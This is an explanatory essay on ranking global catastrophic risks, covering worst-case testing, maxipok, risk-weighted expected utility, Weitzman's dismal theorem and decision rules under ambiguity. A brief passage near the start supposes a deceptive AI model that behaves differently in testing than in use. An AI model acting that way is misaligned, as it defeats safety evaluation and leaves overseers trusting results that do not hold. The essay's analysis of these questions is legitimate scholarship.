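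In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case results or results under deliberate attack. All four were about attacking systems or making them robust, so such tests were part of their topic. None of the other six, which were about training from human feedback or the inner workings of models, did. With ten papers and one person classifying them, the true share could be anywhere between about 17% and 69%.

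The argument is a persuasive objection to average test scores, but not to expected harm. An average test score counts a misspelt word and a disaster as one failure each. Expected harm weights each failure by its severity, so it would also direct attention to the rare disaster. Researchers who report the tail provide information that is needed to calculate expected harm and is missing from an average score.

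Navaie goes further and treats any catastrophic failure rate above zero as unacceptable until researchers have exhaustively analysed and reduced it. Testing cannot show that a rate is zero. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 0.1%, and a limit of one in a billion would take three billion trials. Aviation engineers aim for one in a billion per flight-hour. Navaie uses that target only as an analogy, since alignment has no comparable failure statistics, and asks instead for stronger evidence when the possible harm is worse. The rule of three also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a deceptive model would behave differently.

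Worst-case reports are also hard to compare. The worst failure researchers find depends on how hard they search, so a model that nobody has attacked will look safer than one that experts have attacked for months. Ranking models by their worst known failure would reward developers for testing less, unless the reports state how much testing each model had.

### Maxipok

Nick Bostrom proposed that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule *maxipok*. It ranks risks by exceedance probability, with the threshold at existential catastrophe. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, D ranks first with 0.1% and the other three tie at zero. Unlike ranking by the maximum, maxipok counts making extinction less likely as an improvement, and it ranks extinction risks by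 their probability.

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb and derived it from expected value. If the future could contain an astronomical number of good lives, almost all the expected loss from any hazard comes from its chance of destroying that future. The rule is therefore only as good as the approximation behind it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from a research group that studies the long-term future, argues that the approximation often fails. In its main example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government. If *V* is the value of the future without it, the two options compare as follows:

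- without the world government, 0.99 × *V* = 0.99*V*
- with it, 1 × 0.95*V* = 0.95*V*

The world government gains 1% of the future's value through survival and loses 5% through permanent damage. Forethought generalises this by splitting the effect of an action into two parts. If *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the average value of the future when humanity avoids one, the change in expected value is

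(*P*<sub>new</sub> − *P*<sub>old</sub>) × *K*<sub>old</sub> + *P*<sub>new</sub> × (*K*<sub>new</sub> − *K*<sub>old</sub>).

Maxipok includes only the first part. Leaving out the second makes little difference if nearly all possible futures are either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, because *K* would then hardly vary. Forethought considers several reasons to expect such a split. One is that any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. But a dictator with permanent power might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Another is that value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to reaching. Forethought finds this intuitive but not strong enough to establish the split, and adds that rival groups might divide the future's resources and use them in ways that differ greatly in value.

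Defenders of Maxipok can answer that most changes to society fade over thousands of years, while extinction does not. Forethought replies that advanced AI, a permanent world government or the first claims to resources in space might lock in values and institutions for all time. This is speculative, but even a small chance of permanent damage can change a ranking. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. If a war that killed a tenth of humanity also made every later century 5% worse, the expected loss, which Maxipok leaves out, would be 4% × 5%, or 0.2% of the future's value. That is nearly three times the expected loss from extinction.

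### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

All these rules either follow the probabilities exactly or discard some of them. A ranker might instead keep every outcome but give the bad ones more weight than their probabilities alone would. The best-developed theory of this kind is *risk-weighted expected utility*, by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains its appeal with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an equal chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher average, 50, but it seems rational to choose the first.

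Ordinary expected utility can't explain that choice, because each bird is worth exactly as much to Sheila as the last. Buchak explains it with a *risk function*, *r*, which converts probabilities into weights. It rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. The weight on an outcome *x* with utility *u*(*x*) depends on how *x* compares with the other outcomes, and the value of the whole gamble is

REU = Σ [*r*(P(at least as good as *x*)) − *r*(P(better than *x*))] × *u*(*x*).

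If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, weight shifts from good outcomes to bad ones. Sheila's gamble is then worth 0.5<sup>2</sup> × 100, or 25 birds, so she takes the 49.

If we apply the squared function to D and count each death as −1, the chance of an outcome at least as good as no deaths is 0.999, so that outcome gets a weight of 0.999<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.998. Extinction gets the remaining 0.002, about twice its probability, which raises D's risk-weighted harm from 8 million deaths to about 16 million. The harm roughly doubles because squaring gives the average result of the *worse* of two independent runs of a gamble, and two runs are about twice as likely to include a rare disaster.

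Risks A, B and C come to 175 million, 114 million and 80 million, so the order is still A, B, C, D. To put D above A, a ranker would have to raise probabilities to the 26th power, which means judging each hazard by the worst of 26 runs. Someone that cautious would value Sheila's even chance of 100 birds at less than two millionths of a bird. Risk aversion has more effect if extinction counts for more than the deaths it causes. With the squared function, D comes first once extinction counts as 88 billion deaths, compared with 150 billion when ranking by expected harm.

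Buchak's theory supports giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. Among hazards with equal expected harm, it ranks higher the one whose disaster is rarer but worse. At ordinary levels of caution, though, it gives little support to ranking hazards by their worst case.

"Risk aversion" can also mean other things. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes wanting to avoid the worst states of the world, which it models with Buchak's theory, from not wanting one's own efforts to achieve nothing. The two can favour opposite choices. Work to prevent D has at least a 99.9% chance of making no difference to whether anyone dies, so a donor who hates wasted effort would prefer to reduce A's certain deaths. A third kind is aversion to unknown probabilities, which raises separate questions.

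### The argument for hastening extinction

Risk aversion leads to a more disturbing conclusion if extinction isn't the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew considers an imaginary choice between giving to a charity that reduces the risk of extinction and giving to one that works for a painless end to humanity. He assumes that value is the total of human pleasure minus pain, and describes four futures:

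| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | about 99% | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10<sup>19</sup> |

One unit of value is one year of an extraordinarily happy life. Each charity can change the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other futures gain or lose probability in proportion. Since the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, lowering the chance of extinction by this amount adds about a billion such years to the expected total.

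Pettigrew then uses the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, which is less cautious than squaring. Someone with this attitude to risk would take 36 certain birds over Sheila's gamble. The weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so making a long future more likely lowers the total. Under the theory, the better choice is therefore the charity that hastens extinction.

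The result holds in Pettigrew's model whatever the starting probability of extinction, but at this level of caution the recommendation reverses if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. The result also depends on the one-in-ten-million chance of misery, for which there is no more evidence than for any other figure of that size. Pettigrew doesn't endorse the conclusion, and he leaves open whether the fault lies in the theory of value, the theory of risk or our intuitions.

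He also argues that the conclusion could apply to people who aren't risk-averse. If the leader of a roped group of climbers must decide alone whether to go on in bad weather, and some of the group would rather turn back, it seems right to give their wishes extra weight. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be, so anyone choosing on behalf of humanity might have to be cautious too.

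Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject that step. They suggest that a duty not to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent would explain the intuition about the leader more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. That explanation also fits cases that are difficult for Pettigrew's principle, such as a patient who agrees to a risky but worthwhile operation without telling the doctor how cautious they are.

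They also doubt that a person's attitude to risk shows what is good for that person. Suppose one policy guarantees Ann a small benefit and gives Bob a 1% chance of a large one. Another gives Ann a 98% chance of the small benefit and a 1% chance of the large one, and gives Bob a 2% chance of the small benefit. Buchak's theory allows both to prefer the first policy. Yet the chances can be arranged so that, whatever happens, the two policies produce the same benefits and differ only in who gets them, which gives an impartial planner no reason to prefer either. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason...*, likewise concludes that risk aversion is unjustified when the aim is purely altruistic. If so, Sheila may be cautious about her own birds, but a government ranking global risks for everyone should use the plain probabilities.

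A further difficulty is that large policies change who is born, and so could change how cautious the population is. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who could have a child in her twenties or wait and have a different child. The first child would have equal chances of great happiness and great unhappiness, and would grow up cautious. The later child would be certain to be content, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, she should have had the other according to that child's own attitude to risk, because a cautious person would favour the certain contentment and a risk-lover would favour the gamble.

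Their most practical objection applies even if we accept the risk aversion. If the danger is a long miserable future, people can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Turning a possible miserable future into a happy or middling one is better than turning it into extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. And any realistic attempt to hasten extinction would involve war, disease or dangerous technology, which could leave survivors in the misery the attempt was meant to prevent.

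This answers the case for hastening extinction, but it doesn't solve the problem for worst-case rankings. Anyone who puts extinction at the top is assuming that nothing worse can happen. On a scale that counts suffering, the worst outcome is a long, miserable future, so ranking by maximum harm would put permanent totalitarianism or mass suffering above a nuclear war or pandemic that killed everyone.

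## When expected harm is infinite

The size of the world's population limits expected deaths, but economists usually measure harm as lost welfare, which has no limit in their most common formulas. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman used this to argue that the expected harm from climate change could be infinite. His "dismal theorem" is the main argument that extreme outcomes can make it impossible to compare risks by expected harm.

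### Deriving the dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts with a standard formula for the welfare that people get from consuming an amount *C* of goods and services:

*U*(*C*) = *C*<sup>1−*η*</sup>/(1 − *η*).

Here *η* is relative risk aversion, which the formula assumes is the same for rich and poor. An extra unit of consumption is worth *C*<sup>−*η*</sup>. At *η* = 2, a common choice, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people if their consumption is halved, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to 1% of its original level. As consumption approaches zero, this value grows without limit.

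The model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries from now. Present consumption is 1, future consumption after climate damage is *C*, and *Y* is the natural logarithm of *C*. Weitzman asks how much consumption people today should give up to provide one extra unit in the future for certain. If we ignore the discount for the passage of time, the answer is the expected value of *C*<sup>−*η*</sup>, or E[e<sup>−*ηY*</sup>].

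Suppose first that *Y* follows a bell curve with a known mean *μ* and a known standard deviation *s*. The answer is then

exp(−*ημ* + *η*<sup>2</sup>*s*<sup>2</sup>/2),

which is finite. With *η* = 2, *μ* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, it is 0.22. An extra unit is worth less in the future because people will probably be richer.

Nobody knows *s*, which in Weitzman's model loosely represents how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so analysts have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Weitzman gives them a *prior*, a set of probabilities held before seeing any data, that favours no particular scale. However many observations they then collect, very large values of *s* keep some probability, which shrinks only as a power of *s*. Averaging the bell curves over all possible values of *s* produces a *Student t distribution*, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has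 tails that follow a power law.

The expected value is now infinite. The formula above contains exp(*η*<sup>2</sup>*s*<sup>2</sup>/2), which grows with *s* faster than any negative power of *s* shrinks. More observations make the extreme values less likely, but no finite number of them makes the expected value finite. Weitzman proved a similar result for many distributions besides the bell curve. When *η* is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is also infinite.

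### A floor under consumption

Weitzman did not conclude that society should give up everything to prevent climate change. To get a finite answer, he assumed that consumption cannot fall below a floor, *D*, at which people die. He derived the floor from the *value of a statistical life*, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to prevent one death among them, the value is $10 million. Writing this value as *λ* times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is

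*D* = [1 + (*η* − 1)*λ*]<sup>−1/(*η*−1)</sup>,

which is 1/(1 + *λ*) when *η* is 2. Studies of ordinary risks suggest that *λ* is around 100, which puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption. Weitzman thought that the figure for a whole civilisation, or for life on Earth, would be much higher. A *λ* of 1,000 puts the floor at 0.1%.

The table continues the example above, with Student t distributions in place of the bell curve. Their *degrees of freedom* correspond roughly to the number of observations behind the estimate of *s*. Each figure is the amount of present consumption worth giving up for one unit of future consumption.

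| Floor, as a share of present consumption | *s* known | 10 degrees of freedom | 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 350 |
| 0.0001% | 0.22 | 35 | 47 million |
| No floor | 0.22 | infinite | infinite |

With ten degrees of freedom, raising *λ* from 100 to 1,000 barely changes the answer, although the value without a floor is infinite. With three, it multiplies the answer by about 30. We therefore can't infer from an infinite expectation how much the tail matters in practice, which depends on both the floor and how much we know. Weitzman believed that knowledge of extreme climate change was poor enough for the floor to dominate the answer.

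The floor matters just as much when the probability of disaster is given. In Weitzman's example, where *λ* is 1,000 and *η* is 2, society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If *λ* were 100, the figure would be 33%.

### The tail of climate sensitivity

The evidence for a fat tail came from estimates of *climate sensitivity*, the eventual rise in average temperature if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Without feedbacks, the rise would be about 1.2°C. Warming melts reflective ice, for example, which leads to more warming. If feedbacks have a combined strength *f*, sensitivity is

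*S* = 1.2/(1 − *f*).

*S* is 3°C when *f* is 0.6, 6°C when *f* is 0.8 and 12°C when *f* is 0.9. Overestimating *f* therefore raises the estimate of *S* much more than underestimating *f* by the same amount lowers it, which stretches the upper tail of the distribution for *S*.

Weitzman averaged 22 studies cited in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). He put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 7°C at about 5% and above 10°C at about 1%. Most models left out the methane and carbon dioxide that warming might release from thawing soils. Including those gases added about 0.067 to the feedback factor *f*, which raised a sensitivity of 7°C to 11.5°C. For his main example, he assumed that a doubling of greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude".

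His fellow economist William Nordhaus argued in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that this method of averaging the studies' upper limits exaggerates the uncertainty, because combining independent studies of the same quantity should narrow the range. Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this objection in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He regarded the studies as different models that used different methods, not as repeated measurements, and said that even a 2% chance of a sensitivity above 6.4°C would disturb him.

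Estimates of climate sensitivity have since narrowed. In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C. Its 2021 report, which combined research on clouds, recorded warming and ancient climates, gave a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. That leaves roughly a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C, whereas Weitzman put this 5% threshold at 7°C. If *f* follows a bell curve that fits the 2021 figures, the chance of exceeding 7°C falls from 5% to about 0.9%, and the chance of exceeding 10°C falls from 1% to about 0.2%. With the same allowance for gases released by warming, the 5% threshold falls from 11.5°C to 6.9°C. Some scientists still favour higher values. In 2023 the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues estimated 4.8°C.

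The tail now contains much less probability, but its mathematical shape may be the same. In the feedback model, the probability density of sensitivity *S* eventually falls as 1/*S*<sup>2</sup>, provided that the bell curve for *f* gives some weight to values near 1. Narrowing the bell curve reduces that weight but doesn't change the power. With no floor under consumption, the expected loss could therefore remain infinite even after a fivefold fall in the chance of extreme warming. Because expected loss would not reflect that improvement, it is a poor guide to how dangerous the risk is in this case.

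### Nordhaus and Pindyck on unlimited losses

Nordhaus argued that the theorem needs two strong conditions: a fat enough tail, and a loss of welfare that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He illustrated the second with an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero and that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the standard formula with *η* above 1, society should pay that sum however small the probability of a collision, even one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. No society behaves this way, and Nordhaus preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

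He also looked for fat tails in economic history, using ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. If falls in consumption follow a power law, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite once *η* reaches the tail index. Nordhaus estimated an index of 4.2 for falls of at least 15%, and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply, but he put the threshold for *η* at one more than the index. That rule applies to the exponent for the probability of each exact size, not to the index he estimated. If the lower estimate is right, an *η* of 2.5 would therefore make the expectation infinite. National collapses are also weak evidence about a global one, because other countries could still trade with those affected and send them aid.

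Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that temperatures might have a fat tail but put a limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption. In his model, warming of *T* degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + *T*) of its present level, a loss of 91% at 10°C. He compared a thin-tailed distribution with a fat-tailed one. Both have about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% in the thin-tailed case and 4% in the fat-tailed one. He then assumed that the value of an extra unit stops rising once warming reaches a certain temperature. For *η* = 2, his formulas give these expected values:

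| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 13 | infinite |

If the limit is just below 10°C or lower, the *thin-tailed* risk justifies more spending on prevention because it has a higher chance of moderate warming. The fat-tailed risk justifies more only if damage beyond 10°C still makes consumption more valuable. Pindyck concluded that the whole distribution and the harm at each temperature matter, not whether the tail is fat. In his view, a significant chance of catastrophe can justify expensive insurance even if the tail is thin.

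Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replied that infinity was "a side show". He mainly argued that any method of removing the infinity leaves an answer that depends on details nobody can verify. Pindyck's results support this claim, since moving the limit from 5°C to 15°C reverses the order of the two risks. They also support Pindyck's own point that knowing which risk has the fatter tail is not enough to rank them.

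Weitzman valued a statistical life at 200 years of income to show how large a finite answer could be. With greenhouse gases at 800 parts per million, his fat-tailed distribution gives about a 5% chance of at least 10°C of warming. If that much warming killed everyone, avoiding the risk would be worth about ten years of income per person. His thin-tailed distribution gives a 0.64% chance, which lowers the value to 1.3 years. With the narrower sensitivity range of 2021 and the bell curve for *f*, the chance is about 1.2% and the value is two and a half years. Weitzman himself said the calculation had serious flaws, but it does show that better evidence can change the answer considerably once the loss is finite.

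Weitzman also conceded that a fat tail of temperatures isn't enough by itself. In the model that Nordhaus used, 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%. If the economy would otherwise grow at 2% a year for two centuries, people would still be 44 times as rich as today, instead of 55 times, so even extreme warming would hardly matter. Weitzman thought such a small loss implausible, because past about 11–12°C much of today's population would live in places where heat and humidity could at times kill a person within hours.

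He also argued that if a policymaker thinks a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one are equally likely to be right, policy should be closer to what would be best under the fat-tailed one, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. This is sound when the losses are finite. But if the fat-tailed model predicts an infinite loss, it determines the policy even for someone who thinks it has one chance in a trillion of being right.

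### What the theorem leaves open

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, separated the theorem itself from the conclusions that people drew from it. Weitzman proved that the first tiny transfer of consumption to the future could be infinitely valuable. As Millner explains, other economists had objected that this does not make an unlimited transfer worthwhile. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people in the future will have nothing, and otherwise they will be so rich that extra consumption hardly matters to them. With *η* = 2 and no discount for time, the best transfer is

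√0.01 ÷ (1 + √0.01) ≈ 9%

of present consumption. At a probability of one in a million, it is 0.1%. The first unit is infinitely valuable in both cases, but once people in the future have something to live on, further units are worth much less.

Millner did not think this objection disposes of the theorem, because it assumes that society has a safe way to send consumption to the future. Cutting emissions only changes the odds, and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so some risk of disaster remains. He therefore worked out when the expected loss is infinite under a given climate policy. Suppose that the probability of each exact temperature falls as *T*<sup>−*g*</sup>, and that at high temperatures consumption falls as *T*<sup>−*γ*</sup>. For *η* above 1, the expected loss is finite only if

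*g* > 1 + *γ*(*η* − 1).

In the feedback model, *g* is 2. With Nordhaus's damage function, where *γ* is 2, the loss is infinite once *η* reaches 1.5. With a steeper function of Weitzman's, where *γ* is about 6.7, the loss is infinite once *η* reaches 1.15. If policy cannot make the tail thinner, the loss stays infinite however much society spends.

Physics limits how quickly such temperatures could arrive. The higher the climate sensitivity, the longer the oceans take to warm, so even an unlimited sensitivity can produce only limited warming by any given date. This removes the fat tail of temperatures for that date, but not necessarily the infinite loss. Millner points out that consumption would presumably reach zero well before the air was hot enough to boil blood. If there is any chance of zero consumption, the standard formula gives an infinite expected loss whenever *η* is 1 or more,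 even without a fat tail.

The theorem also depends on how the analyst represents ignorance about *s*. Millner says that another standard method gives a prior that shrinks exponentially, which leads to a thin-tailed distribution for growth. But if growth follows a bell curve for each value of *s*, the expectation is still infinite, because exp(*η*<sup>2</sup>*s*<sup>2</sup>/2) grows faster than the prior shrinks. The expectation is finite only if the prior gives much less probability to very large values of *s*.

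Millner finds the objections to the utility function the most convincing. The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that any unbounded utility function gives some gambles an infinite expected value, a problem that also arises in ethics. On this view, an infinite willingness to pay results from the welfare formula, not from anything about the climate. Millner suggests a similar formula in which even zero consumption is only finitely bad. The expectation is then finite, but in his example it varies by a factor of about 100 million depending on the parameter that sets how bad zero consumption is. He cites a theorem that if utility is bounded, outcomes below a certain probability, which depends on the bound, cannot affect the choice between two policies.

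Choosing the bound means deciding how bad the end of humanity would be. Weitzman's model describes average consumption falling towards zero but has no term for the number of people alive, although most of them would die long before consumption reached zero. The floor *D* therefore takes the place of the judgement needed for the invented risks, about how many deaths extinction should count as.

### Ranking risks with infinite expectations

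If two risks both have infinite expected harm, expected harm can't rank one above the other. Making one disaster a thousand times more probable leaves its expected harm infinite. Ranking by the maximum doesn't help, because both maxima are infinite too. One risk can still rank above another if it has the higher chance of exceeding every level of harm, since that comparison doesn't need an average. But for many pairs of risks, including every pair among the four invented risks, neither has the higher chance at every level.

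Weitzman faced this problem himself when he listed other possible catastrophes to which his theorem might apply, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation, biotechnology and runaway computer systems. He thought climate change was the most worrying, but he based that judgment on comparisons of probability and knowledge rather than on the theorem. He estimated that a climate disaster was thousands of times as likely as a large asteroid impact over the next two centuries, and he argued that astronomers know far more about asteroids. For genetically modified crops, he reasoned that countless combinations of genes had already arisen through evolution without producing a plant that overran the wild. Such comparisons are inconclusive for engineered pathogens and advanced AI, for which the evidence is at least as thin as it is for extreme warming.

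A floor under consumption makes every expectation finite and so restores a complete ranking, but it also influences the order. Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance of cutting the world's consumption by 90%, and another has a one-in-2,000 chance of pushing it down to the floor. With *η* = 2, the loss of welfare is 1/*C* − 1, which is 9 for a 90% cut and exactly *λ* at the floor. The expected losses are:

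- for the 90% cut, 0.01 × 9 = 0.09
- for the fall to the floor, 0.0005 × *λ*

The second hazard ranks higher when *λ* is above 180. Weitzman valued a statistical life at about 100 years of consumption in 2009 and 200 years of income in 2011, so the second hazard ranks lower with his 2009 figure and higher with his 2011 figure.

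## When the probabilities are unknown

Ranking by expected harm requires a probability for every outcome. The invented risks have exact probabilities, but nobody knows the chance that AI or an engineered pathogen will end humanity, and the groups' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament differed by up to a factor of a hundred. Economists call this *ambiguity*, which means that the probabilities are unknown, not just the outcome. Several rules for choosing under ambiguity give extra weight to the worst case, so they might seem to justify worst-case rankings.

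### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but with either colour they would rather draw from the first urn. Many still prefer the first urn when it holds only 49 balls of their colour.

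His second example has one urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone draws a ball, and four bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

People commonly prefer I to II and IV to III. Each choice seems reasonable, but together they violate an axiom of expected utility theory that the statistician Leonard Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some event, the size of that amount should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow. Raising that payment to $100 turns I into III and II into IV, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

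No probabilities can explain the common choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black. Preferring IV to III implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, which means black is more likely than red. Ellsberg found that many thoughtful people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after seeing the conflict. The usual explanation is that people are averse to ambiguity, although *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* (Whelan, 2025) questions the standard grounds for ruling out ordinary risk aversion.

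Ellsberg thought that people were responding to the quality of their information as well as to the prizes and their likelihood. Ambiguity can be high even with plentiful information if the evidence is unreliable or experts disagree. Forecasts of extinction from AI fit this description.

All four bets pay $0 at worst and $100 at best, so someone who compared only those outcomes would be indifferent between the bets and have no reason to make these choices. The bets differ in their worst *expectation*. Bet I pays $33 on average whatever the urn contains, while the average for bet II could be $0.

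### Three rules for a range of probabilities

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a theory on this idea, called *maxmin expected utility*. The decision-maker starts with a set *C* of probability distributions that the evidence does not exclude, works out the expected utility of each option under every distribution in the set, and judges the option by the lowest result:

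*V*(*f*) = min<sub>*P*∈*C*</sub> E<sub>*P*</sub>[*u*(*f*)].

Here *f* is the option, *u*(*f*) is the utility of its outcome, and E<sub>*P*</sub> is the average under distribution *P*. To rank harms, we take the highest expected harm instead of the lowest expected utility. The tail mean has the same form, but here the width of the set of distributions can reflect the evidence on each hazard.

The second rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, also takes account of the best case. If *w* is the weight on the worst case, a hazard's score is

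*w* × (highest expected harm) + (1 − *w*) × (lowest expected harm).

A weight of *w* = 1 on the worst case gives the maxmin rule. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, calls the weighted rule α-maximin, but her α is the weight on the best case, so it equals 1 − *w*.

Both rules ignore everything between the two ends of the range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a third rule that uses the whole range. It ranks options by

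E<sub>*μ*</sub>[*φ*(E<sub>*π*</sub>[*u*(*f*)])].

Each *π* is one candidate distribution, and *μ* gives the probability that each candidate is the right one. The function *φ* adjusts each candidate's expected utility before averaging. If *φ* is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected utility with averaged probabilities. If *φ* curves downwards, candidates that give the option a low expected utility count for more. The model thus represents people's uncertainty about the distribution (*μ*) separately from how much they mind that uncertainty (*φ*).

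### Applying the rules to the four risks

Suppose that D's probability could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5%, and that the other risks are less ambiguous. Their expected deaths are then:

| Risk | Lowest expected deaths | Highest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 140 million | 160 million |
| B | 30 million | 90 million |
| C | 20 million | 80 million |
| D | 0.8 million | 400 million |

The maxmin rule compares the right-hand column and gives the order D, A, B, C. Under the Hurwicz rule, the order depends on the weight. D scores 0.8 + 399.2*w* and A scores 140 + 20*w*, in millions, so D passes A when

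*w* > 139.2 ÷ 379.2 ≈ 0.37.

D passes C at a weight of about 0.06 and B at about 0.09. A weight of 0.5 is neutral between the best and worst cases, so even a mild aversion to ambiguity would put D first. But using the neutral weight already amounts to giving D a probability of about 2.5%, 25 times the original 0.1%.

The smooth model makes this assumption explicit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the highest figure in every range is correct and an 80% chance that the lowest is. D's expected toll is then 81 million and A's is 144 million, so someone who is neutral about ambiguity ranks A first. Now let *φ*(*x*) = −*x*<sup>2</sup>, where *x* is minus the expected number of deaths. With this function, D's ambiguous toll is as bad as a known toll of √(0.2 × 400<sup>2</sup> + 0.8 × 0.8<sup>2</sup>), or 179 million. A's is as bad as a known toll of 144 million, so D ranks first. D ranks first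 whenever the chance that the high figures are correct exceeds about 13%, whereas for someone neutral about ambiguity that chance must exceed 37%.

The drawback is that a ranker who could not give D a probability must now give probabilities to D's possible probabilities. Denti and Pomatto (2022) showed that the model's components can be worked out from a person's choices. They also studied the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. D's probability cannot be learned from repeated outcomes, as an urn's contents can be learned from repeated draws, because human extinction cannot be observed repeatedly.

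### The worst probability and the worst event

In this example, the maxmin rule and ranking by the largest possible toll both put D first, but for different reasons. The maxmin rule calculates expected harm as usual, using the worst probability that the evidence allows. Ranking by the largest toll ignores how probable that toll is.

The two rankings can respond differently to new evidence. Suppose research lowers D's upper probability from 5% to just under 2%. D's highest expected toll then falls below 160 million, and A returns to first place under the maxmin rule. A ranking by the maximum doesn't change, because D's largest possible toll is still eight billion.

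The two methods give the same result only under complete ignorance. If D's probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, its highest expected toll is eight billion, the same as its maximum. Ellsberg thought complete ignorance was rare or nonexistent, though considerable ignorance was common. In his urn example, people know that exactly a third of the balls are red. Among global risks, humanity's long survival rules out a high yearly chance of extinction from natural pathogens, and even among the most worried forecasters, not all put the chance of extinction from AI near 100%.

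Under the maxmin rule, though, the upper end of the range decides everything. If rankers include every published estimate, the most pessimistic forecaster sets the order. Ellsberg rejected the rule on its own for this reason, since it ignores evidence about which probabilities are more likely. He combined the worst expectation with a best estimate, weighted by *ρ*, the decision-maker's confidence in that estimate. For harms, his rule becomes

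*ρ* × (best estimate) + (1 − *ρ*) × (highest expected harm).

If the original figures are the best estimates, 150 million for A and 8 million for D, D ranks first unless the ranker's confidence exceeds about 63%. Better evidence affects this ranking by narrowing the range and raising *ρ*.

Another solution is to keep extreme probabilities in the set but subtract a penalty for implausibility from each one's expected harm before looking for the highest. Economists call this the *variational model*. Millner (2025), in *Ambiguity and the language of long run risk*, uses a mathematical correspondence between this model and valuing assets and public projects over very long periods. The size of the penalty is still a judgement, but no single forecaster can determine the ranking just by naming a higher number.

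### Is aversion to ambiguity rational?

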